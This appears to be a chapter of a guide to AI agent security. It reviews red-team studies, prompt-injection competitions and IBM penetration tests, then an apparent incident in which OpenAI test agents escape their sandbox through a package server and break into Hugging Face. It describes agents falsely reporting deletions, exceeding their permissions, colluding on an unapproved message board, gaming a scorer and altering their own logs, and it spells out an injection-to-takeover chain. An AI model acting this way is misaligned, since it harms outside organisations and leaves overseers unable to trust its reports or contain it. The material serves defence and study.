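Some of the successful defences were weaker than they looked. Gabriele emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him. But they confirmed their view by asking Andy's Discord account, and an impostor who controlled it would have given the same answer. They then treated their agreement as extra evidence, even though both had relied on the same account.

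The study can't show which model is safer, because the researchers didn't try the same attacks on both. The four failures described in detail above all involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, but even agents with the same model could respond differently. Natalie asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file, and only Mira did it. When the two agents later discussed this on Discord, Doug warned that Natalie was probing their systems, and Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests from her. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will respond in another agent or another conversation.

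### What the agents lacked

Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the lack of a stakeholder model, meaning a consistent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is talking to, who else its actions might affect, and what it owes each of them. OpenClaw's instructions identify the agent's owner, but the model can't verify that a particular message comes from that person. The researchers found that, in practice, agents tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively".

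The clearest example of coercion began with a mistake by Ash, which had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained, and Ash offered to remove his name. Alex rejected this and every later offer as inadequate. Ash went on to remove the researchers' names and details from its memory files, show him a record of what it had deleted, and agree to leave the server. It also stopped helping people who had no part in the dispute. After more than an hour, Ash's owner, Chris, noticed the problem and told Ash that it could stay, and it immediately agreed.

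The agents also lacked what the researchers call a self-model, the ability to recognise when a task exceeds their competence and should be handed over. The researchers borrow a scale of autonomy from zero to five, on which a level-two agent carries out well-defined tasks and a level-three agent can also recognise when to call a person. They place their agents' understanding at level two, although the agents could install software and change their own configuration, actions that belong at level four.

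This gap appeared in some routine requests. When a non-owner asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no condition for stopping and announced "Setup Complete!" When Ash and Flux were asked to respond to each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In another test, Natalie sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, enough to put an email server out of service. The agent receiving them didn't warn its owner.

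Third, the agents lacked a reliable private place to work. Even if an agent's reasoning stays hidden, the files it writes or the messages it posts may reveal the same information. For example, Ash announced in a public channel that it would reply privately. A private workspace would help only if the agent also kept track of who could see each of its other channels.

False reports also recur across the cases. Besides claiming to have deleted the secret, Ash told people "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, then answered the next person who wrote to it. It couldn't keep that promise because it had no way to mute a channel. Ash also told Alex that its record of him was gone, when it had removed his name from the files but not from the current conversation. The researchers worry about such reports because people and other software may base later decisions on them.

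The diagnosis is plausible, but the case studies don't test it. To test it, the team would have needed to give some agents better information about their owners and see whether those agents failed less often. A simpler explanation for several of the cases is that nobody had given the software a rule about who could request what, so the model had to work it out from the conversation.

### Engineering gaps and deeper limits

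Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering can probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. The missing email deletion tool is clearly contingent. They regard prompt injection as fundamental, for the same reason as the NCSC. Some problems are both. For example, an engineer can add a private workspace, but the agent may still fail to understand that other people can see what it writes elsewhere.

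They count Ash's acceptance of the false Chris as an example of the fundamental problem, even with an authentication layer. That is partly right, because a message from the real Chris could include text written by someone else, and the model might follow it. But the attacker in the laboratory had only changed his display name, and ordinary software could have rejected him by comparing two ID numbers. I would therefore class that failure as contingent.

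The researchers also doubt that more software around the model can close the gap between what agents can do and what they understand. They warn that making agents more capable without addressing this gap could make them less safe. For a deployer, though, it may be enough to have the harness block dangerous actions, such as Ash's email reset, whether or not the agent understands why they are dangerous.

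### Had the guidance missed these failures?

OWASP published its list of ten agent risks two months before the experiment, so the team could have consulted it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their guide after the paper appeared, so the guide isn't evidence of what the agencies had foreseen.

The table below compares nine failures with both documents. OWASP's entries are broad, and matching them to a particular failure takes judgement, so that column shows only whether an entry describes the failure. A control from the guide counts as workable if the laboratory could have applied it without new research.

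| Failure in the laboratory | OWASP list, December 2025 | Six-agency guide, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a non-owner 124 email records | Named: misuse of privileges (ASI03) | Named, with a workable control: verify the caller's identity |
| Accepts a false owner | Partly named: misuse of identity (ASI03) | Named, with a workable control: verify identity at each request |
| Disables its email to protect a secret | Named in general terms: harmful use of a legitimate tool (ASI02) | Named, with a workable control: human approval for resets and deletions |
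| Reports a deletion that didn't happen | Partly named: users' excessive trust (ASI09) and deceptive agents (ASI10) | Named, with a workable control: check reports against system logs |
| Discloses a Social Security number in a longer email | Partly named: misuse of access (ASI03) | Named in general terms, with a partial control: data loss prevention |
| Follows rules that an outsider can edit | Named: poisoned memory (ASI06) | Named, with a workable control: integrity checks on an agent's tasks and constraints |
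| Starts processes that never stop | Partly named: agents that drift from their purpose (ASI10) | Named, with a workable control: limits on resources and long-running tasks |
| Posts private matters in a public channel | Absent | Absent as a specific failure, though general controls on outgoing information apply |
| Makes ever larger concessions to an angry person | Absent | Mentioned only as "sycophantic" behaviour, with no specific control |

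Summaries from several security companies support the looser matches with OWASP. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* lists confused deputies and fake personas under that entry. Descope includes self-repeating actions under ASI10 and notes under ASI09 that many users trust an agent's output uncritically. Auth0, however, describes ASI09 as agents manipulating people, whereas here a person, Alex, manipulated an agent, Ash.

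Shapira and colleagues made a similar comparison with OWASP's older list for applications built on language models. They found that five of its ten categories matched failures in their study: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, leaks of an agent's instructions, and unlimited consumption of resources. Most of the failures were of kinds already known.

The guide's advice on false reports is particularly good. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend independent monitoring that compares an agent's reports with system logs, and alerts when an agent's actions differ from its stated intentions. A deployer would still have to choose the right log. The log on Ash's machine would have shown a successful reset, which seems consistent with Ash's report. Only the email provider's records or the mailbox itself could show that the message was still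 there.

The agencies also say that "system resets" and "deletion of critical records" need a person's approval, and what Ash did was very close to these. Their advice on approval covers who decides when an agent must ask for it, but not who can give it. Combined with their advice to verify callers' identity, it would have ruled out Natalie as an approver, although a deployer would have to make that connection.

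Most of the guide's advice on identity is about agents proving who they are to other software. A single line covers the practice that would have stopped the false Chris, which is checking callers against groups of users or agents. That line refers to calls between programs, so a person setting up a chat agent might not realise that it also applies to a message on Discord.

The guide's control would prevent the disclosure of emails, but it can make an agent less useful. If only Danny can ask Jarvis about his mail, Aditya gets nothing. But people often want an agent to deal with others on their behalf, which requires sharing some information with those others. The owner would then have to decide in advance what each person may know, or approve each disclosure. The clerk's mailbox agent has the same problem, since it can't answer a supplier's question about an invoice without revealing something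 from her records.

The last two rows of the table come closest to showing a real gap. An approval rule could have stopped Ash from deleting its memory under pressure, but neither document warns deployers that someone might wear an agent down by refusing its apologies. Neither addresses whether the agent knows who can read a given channel. Australia's National AI Centre has since offered broader advice that helps with both problems. Its *When AI agents interact* tells organisations whose agents deal with anonymous people to assume that someone may manipulate the agents, and to limit what those agents can access.

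### The limits that the researchers left out

An obvious objection to the study is that the researchers created many of the problems themselves. They gave the agents unrestricted shell access and no limits on tools, which the agencies' guide would rule out. On this view, the failures don't reveal much about agents that have those restrictions.

The researchers took some precautions, keeping the agents on separate machines, away from anyone's personal files, and requiring a token to use the web interface. OpenClaw doesn't separate an agent from its user's files by default, so in this respect the laboratory's setup was safer than that of many home users. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes similarly broad access in OpenClaw's code as of February, so the permissions the laboratory gave its agents were not unusual for OpenClaw at the time, though they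 would have been reckless in a company that followed the guidance.

Shapira and colleagues describe their system as an early prototype and don't claim that its agents were well protected. They list an owner who "did not configure access controls" among those who might be to blame for the loss of Ash's email, but they leave the question of responsibility open.

The objection applies better to some of the failures than to others. Without a shell, Ash probably couldn't have wiped its email software or started endless background programs. If it hadn't been able to edit its own instructions, the false Chris would have done less damage. But Jarvis needed to read Danny's email and reply to people to manage his mailbox, and those permissions were enough for it to disclose the Social Security number. The same is true of Ash and the 124 records. Least privilege wouldn't have prevented these leaks without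 a separate check on who was asking.

A more informative experiment would repeat the attacks while adding one limit at a time. The researchers could first remove the shell, then have the harness verify the owner's ID, then require the owner's approval before the agent shared email with anyone new. With enough attempts at each stage, they could measure how much each limit helped and how much ordinary work it prevented.

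Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly* reported the study's findings and noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The study would be hard to repeat exactly, because it depended on twenty people improvising against agents whose memories changed from day to day. Later researchers have tested the same family of agents more systematically. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) automates the attacks and cites ClawsBench, which evaluates agents in simulated workspaces. Automated tests can run the same attack often enough to estimate how frequently it succeeds, but they may be worse at inventing attacks like Negev's holidays.

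## Attack competitions and penetration tests

The researchers who attacked six OpenClaw agents in a university laboratory showed that agents can fail, but not how often. Public competitions give a better idea of how often agents fail, because they collect hundreds of thousands of attempts against many models. In penetration tests, specialists try to break into a particular system. They make far fewer attempts, but they also examine the software around the model. The competitions suggest that the best models have become much harder to trick since 2025, while the penetration tests found old and avoidable weaknesses in the surrounding software.

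### The 2025 competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest of its kind up to then. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents that ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. One agent acted as a medical clerk and had to keep each patient's records from other patients. Participants could talk to an agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read, and they didn't know which model they were attacking.

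About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 violations of the agents' rules, a success rate of about 3.4%. According to Gray Swan, the rates for individual models ranged from about 1.5% to 6.5% per chat. Anthropic's models did best, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst. But participants repeatedly got every model to break its rules in every kind of scenario they tried.

Zou and colleagues also calculate the overall success rate per user session rather than per attempt, which gives a higher figure of 12.7%. By that measure, direct requests succeeded 5.7% of the time, and planted instructions, which an agent can encounter when it reads a mailbox, succeeded 27.1% of the time.

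The researchers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attack produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten attacks were enough to produce a violation in nearly every scenario. These rates are higher because the attacks had already worked at least once. All of the figures are for models from early 2025, so they shouldn't be used to judge current models.

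### Attacks that work on several models

Attackers can often reuse an attack across models, which saves them the work of designing a new one for each. Zou and colleagues found that attacks that beat the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, which an attacker could reuse just by swapping in a new harmful task, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

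A second competition tested only attacks that used planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message also hid what it had done. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

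The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. People who use the other models therefore have reason to worry when an attack succeeds against the strongest one.

Larger and more capable models weren't reliably safer. In the 2025 competition, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but wasn't proportionally safer, and letting models reason for longer made little difference. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models. Capability may matter more within a model family, since Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the smaller Sonnet and Haiku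 models. A newer model can also be much safer than its predecessor. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The developer's training methods probably matter more than the model's size. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped to analyse the second competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that comparisons like this can help people choose a model. The choice of model is therefore one of the few ways a deployer can influence how often injections succeed against an agent.

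### Results from 2026

The best rates have since fallen a long way. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures that Anthropic published in July for a test built from planted instructions:

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
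| Claude Sonnet 5 | not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not quoted | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not quoted | 43.9% |

According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the test with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes. It uses 1,130 attacks that work in many situations. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of browser agents, none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios.

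Anthropic helped build the test on which its own model scored best. Gray Swan also gives the competitions' sponsors data on successful attacks to help them improve their models, and some of the improvement may be limited to similar attacks.

In OpenAI's own tests, planted instructions succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna did best of the three here but worst in Anthropic's table, so the two tests would lead a deployer to choose different models.

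Other tests from 2026 found much higher attack success rates. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded against models with no added defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that some models that resist nearly all of the competition's attacks fail against a stronger automated attacker.

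### Why a low success rate is weak protection

Low rates add up over many attempts, just as they did over a thousand permission prompts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 2% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
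|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

Cutting the attack success rate from 2% to 0.2% raises the number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success from 35 to about 350. That helps if each attempt takes effort or risks exposure, but much less if the attacker can send 350 emails automatically.

The formula usually overstates how fast the risk grows, because real attempts aren't independent. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

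One likely reason is that an average combines easy and hard targets. Suppose that attacks succeed 20% of the time in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 2%, but if an attacker makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%. This is reassuring for most deployers, but they can't tell from the average whether they are in the vulnerable tenth.

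Whether the attempts are independent also doesn't matter to an attacker who will accept any victim. If he sends one email to each of 10,000 agents and the average success rate is 0.2%, he can expect about 20 successes either way.

The competition rates are probably higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve at first, because participants could read the conversation before the injection, knew exactly which action to aim for, and saw how the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But they found that successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

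Few developers publish enough to show how the risk grows as attackers make repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared the documents for Claude Opus 4.8 and its rivals, only Anthropic gave success rates for repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score.

### Two penetration tests

Competitions mostly test how a model responds to hostile text. A penetration test can also show what an attacker gains once the model follows it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes two tests that Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed commercial agent products.

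One product was an assistant for programmers on GitHub. When a project's owner attached a special tag to a bug report, the assistant copied the project, looked for the cause and proposed a fix. The testers found that a stranger with permission only to file bug reports could take over the environment in which the assistant ran:

1. The stranger files a report containing instructions hidden by its formatting. The owner sees an ordinary report, but the assistant receives the full text.
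2. The owner tags the report, which starts the assistant.
3. The assistant follows the hidden instructions and runs a command from its allow list. Two commands on the list, for editing text and finding files, have little-known features that can run other programs.
4. The attacker's program connects to an outside server, since no control restricts outgoing connections.
5. Through that connection, the attacker reaches internal storage that holds copies of other projects.

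An attacker could also do harm without taking over anything. The assistant often relied on a false error message over the actual code, so a stranger could influence the fix it proposed. Its replies to failed attacks also gave detailed feedback, so attackers could practise on their own project until an attack worked, then use it on a more valuable one.

The other product let customers build and publish chat agents. Customers could run any Python code on the provider's servers, because the developers expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. The model identified one of the testers' requests as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran the code anyway. A debugging feature also let testers run code without involving the model.

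The findings from both tests can be divided into ten weaknesses:

| Weakness | Where it lay | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant believes a false bug report | Model | Treat reports as untrusted |
| The agent runs code it has recognised as unsafe | Model | Run the code in a sandbox |
| The assistant follows text that its owner can't see | Both | Detect or remove hidden text |
| Replies help attackers to improve failed attacks | Ordinary software | Give less detail |
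| Permitted commands can run other programs | Ordinary software | Restrict what each command can do |
| Code can connect to any outside server | Ordinary software | Allow only approved destinations |
| Code can reach internal systems and secrets | Ordinary software | Least privilege |
| A debugging feature runs any code directly | Ordinary software | Run the code in a sandbox |
| Stored data survives from one session to the next | Ordinary software | Erase it after each session |
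| Monitoring trusts traffic from the agent | Ordinary software | Log and check the agent's actions |

Seven of the ten findings were entirely in ordinary software, though someone else might divide them differently. Both products let agents run arbitrary code with too many privileges and open outgoing connections. Without these faults, an attacker would have gained much less by tricking the model.

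Most of the missing controls were known before AI agents existed. The developers' explanations suggest they thought they were already protected. The GitHub assistant's team said an owner who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The developers also relied on cloud monitoring that had worked for earlier products, but it didn't flag the testers' activity because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

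Eykholt and colleagues reported the problems to the products' owners in enough detail to fix them, but they don't say what the owners fixed. Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The researchers recommend giving developers ready-made, easy-to-add sandboxes, because most developers aren't experts in securing agents.

### Harmless steps that combine into an attack

Some attacks combine steps that would each look acceptable alone. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, to test agents that use several of them together. It checks what happened in those services, such as whether money moved, so a false report from the agent can't hide a successful attack.

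In one of their examples, the attacker wants the user's agent to pay him. An email gets the agent to add a to-do item for changing the user's emergency contact to the attacker. A Slack message adds another item, for sending a deposit to the emergency contact. A calendar note then prompts the agent to work through the list. Each step looks like an ordinary task, so a filter that checks each message separately may find nothing suspicious.

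In another example, an attacker forges an email thread in which the user seems to have approved the release of confidential customer data. The agent reads the thread, infers that it has permission, and sends the data out. This attack defeats human approval that exists only as text the agent reads, but it wouldn't defeat an approval step in which software asks the user directly.

Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it, so a tester who read only the final message would record a successful refusal. Chen and colleagues suspect that this happens because the agents request several tool calls at once, without considering the consequences of each.

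Agents built with Google's kit failed 55.7% of the time when attacked with planted instructions. Even Claude Code, the most resistant agent in the study, failed in about a quarter of tests. These rates aren't comparable with the competitions' rates per attempt, because the study used attacks that had already been refined against a stand-in agent. Within the study, attacks hidden in skills or tools worked better than those in emails and documents. Email, chat and calendar services were more exposed than payment services, where agents often ignored even obvious injections.

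Tests that record only whether an attack succeeded can also miss how close it came. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) measures how far an agent gets through the steps an attacker wants. An ordinary test counts an agent as safe if it looks up an account and prepares a transfer but fails on the last step, even though a slightly different attack might complete the transfer. When Zhu and Yang used this measure to improve attacks on simulated Slack tasks, the attacks reached a success rate of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method.

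### Where checklists fall short

A checklist can record whether a control exists, but it usually shows little about how well the control works. The GitHub assistant had human approval, an allow list of commands and monitoring, all of which the Five Eyes agencies recommend, but the testers got past all three. The owner couldn't see what she was approving, the permitted commands could do more than the developers realised, and the monitoring didn't flag the agent as suspicious.

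Attackers also look for what a control fails to block. The assistant's developers had banned one dangerous option of the file-finding command, so the testers used another option that did much the same thing. Banning that option too would have fixed the weakness, but another permitted command had a similar one.

Combinations of tools are even harder to list. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, not counting the order in which it uses them or the text it might read along the way. No deployer will review all of these by hand. Limits on the final action, such as a list of approved payees, are more practical because they apply whatever steps led to the action.

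A fixed set of test attacks also becomes less useful over time. The attacks saved from the 2025 competition had beaten most models within ten attempts. According to TechFeed, by July 2026 Claude models resisted nearly all of them, and Anthropic had replaced the test. Andy Zou warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that such tests create a false sense of security, a problem that AutoDojo's rewritten attacks exposed. CAISI wants security tests to keep changing. Gray Swan now repeats its competition with new scenarios and had held six rounds by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

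Checklists are still useful. A basic one would have caught the unrestricted outgoing connections in both IBM tests, at much lower cost than hiring testers. It makes sense for a deployer to start by fixing the problems a checklist can catch, then pay testers to look for the ones nobody thought to list.

### The limits of red-teaming

Failed attacks can't prove that an agent has no weaknesses. In June 2026, Willison discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He still advised against using an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would suggest a true success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like the ones already tried.

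Testers' findings also depend on what the organisers ask them to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, then reports 22,500 simulated attacks that varied the instructions given to an automated attacker. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of it. The paper concludes that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". Because the attacks were automated, the effects may differ for people attacking agents.

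Prizes can influence the results too. The 2025 competition rewarded participants for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Such prizes encourage participants to reuse a template that works and to prefer quick, obvious successes over slow, subtle ones. In the second competition, the most widely effective template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, and all 63 attacks based on it came from one person. The organisers discouraged obvious attacks by requiring concealment, but they also limited each attack to a single turn. This ruled out anything like the editable "constitution" that a visitor in the university laboratory planted and later changed.

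Competitions also reveal little about failures that involve no attacker, such as the loss of Summer Yue's email. They often test models in simulated settings, so a deployer's complete product may be safer or more vulnerable than the model's score suggests. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a newer Gray Swan contest, a three-week bug bounty, that addresses this second problem by having people attack the harnesses of agents already in use.

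## Agents that reached outside systems from AI laboratories in 2026

AI laboratories deploy agents too, and in some tests they run their most capable models with few safeguards. A laboratory learns little about how well a model can attack computers if a filter stops it from trying, so the test environment has to contain whatever the model does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped such an environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Most of the causes were familiar, such as shared credentials, an open network path, and a failure to stop a test after an alert, but the agents' cooperation with one another was much harder to foresee.

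### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to talk to each other on a message board that nobody had approved, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

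The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. Artifactory is the service the agents used to download software packages.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
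| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that they needn't stop the run |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI discovers the intrusion and rebuilds the service |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
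| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face reported no effect on customers' other models and datasets.

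### What was closed and what was open

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed software packages for their work, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, which could fetch material from outside. Many of them used the same Artifactory credential.

This left the agents an indirect route to the internet through Artifactory, and a shared place to write. They had to find previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, but they could build the first message board just by leaving files where others would find them. METR understands that Artifactory was never designed to keep its users from seeing each other's activity.

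On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then connected through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had given it access to and that had its own internet connection. The invoice clerk's sandbox has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it doesn't restrict a send tool that runs outside it.

Nobody can patch an unknown flaw, but a deployer can assume that such flaws exist and put a second barrier behind the first. OpenAI no longer wants to assume that any single control will hold, and now recommends several independent ones for each security objective. Governments had already published much the same advice on isolation.

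OpenAI says it chose the weaker arrangement to balance security against usefulness, based on the threats it understood at the time, because some tasks needed packages or web pages. In a later post on its safeguards, it says that meeting higher security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The control for the network route was therefore known but expensive. The shared credential is harder to excuse, since OpenAI removed it from new work within two days of finding the intrusion.

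### The warnings before July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory 55 days before OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face attack.

The decision on 27 June to let the ExploitGym run continue was probably the most damaging. The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders had identified both the run and its improvised message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders thought the run could continue.

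In early July, OpenAI responded more firmly by taking Artifactory offline, revoking the agents' credentials, blocking the routes it knew they had used and rebuilding the service. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how important the message board was. When the tests resumed, agents soon found another way to leave messages in the same service. In October, three US agencies published practices advising developers to confirm containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew of, but that did not confirm that the agents were contained.

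Rebuilding the server also couldn't change what the model had learned. Wiping a compromised machine normally removes whatever an intruder left there, but the next agents to use this one had already learned to look for a way around its limits. OpenAI had trained the internal research model while the earlier board and internet route were available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more often as training went on and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

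OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. That may explain why its first repairs focused on the software. On 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the attack, the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a related case in which it had paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had not caught.

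### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the attack first. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

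OpenAI discovered the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face while investigating an alert about a separate intrusion into its own research systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised some as ones it had already replaced. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar incident. An earlier alert also helps only if someone then stops the agents, which nobody did in June.

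### What the agents were trying to do

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. That sounds like an odd reason to break into a company, but METR's reconstruction makes sense of it:

1. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.
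2. The agents looked for a way to cheat, found each other, and within hours had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks.
3. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way.
4. They thought that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face might show how to deceive the scorer.

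In fact, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

Other accounts give a simpler motive. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agent was looking for benchmark data and reference solutions, and OpenAI also says its models were searching for answers. METR is the better source on this point because it examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers. The accounts agree that the agents wanted to pass their test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

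According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

#### How they worked together

Agents first used the board to ask for help, but their activity there came to resemble that of an organisation. One agent with an unusually large budget for its task handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them. Agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, and "recruiters" pressured agents that were low on budget to volunteer too.

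METR believes the group reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone. For example, an agent can't come back after submitting its answer to report how the scorer reacted, but before it stops, it can arrange for information to reach the others later.

#### Whether the logs can be trusted

At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in altering parts of them, so that the record showed a different action from the one the agent had taken. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests.

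OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR says altered results did appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report settles this, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. This matters to deployers because the usual advice for catching a dishonest agent is to compare its claims with a log it can't change.

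#### The limits of METR's investigation

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

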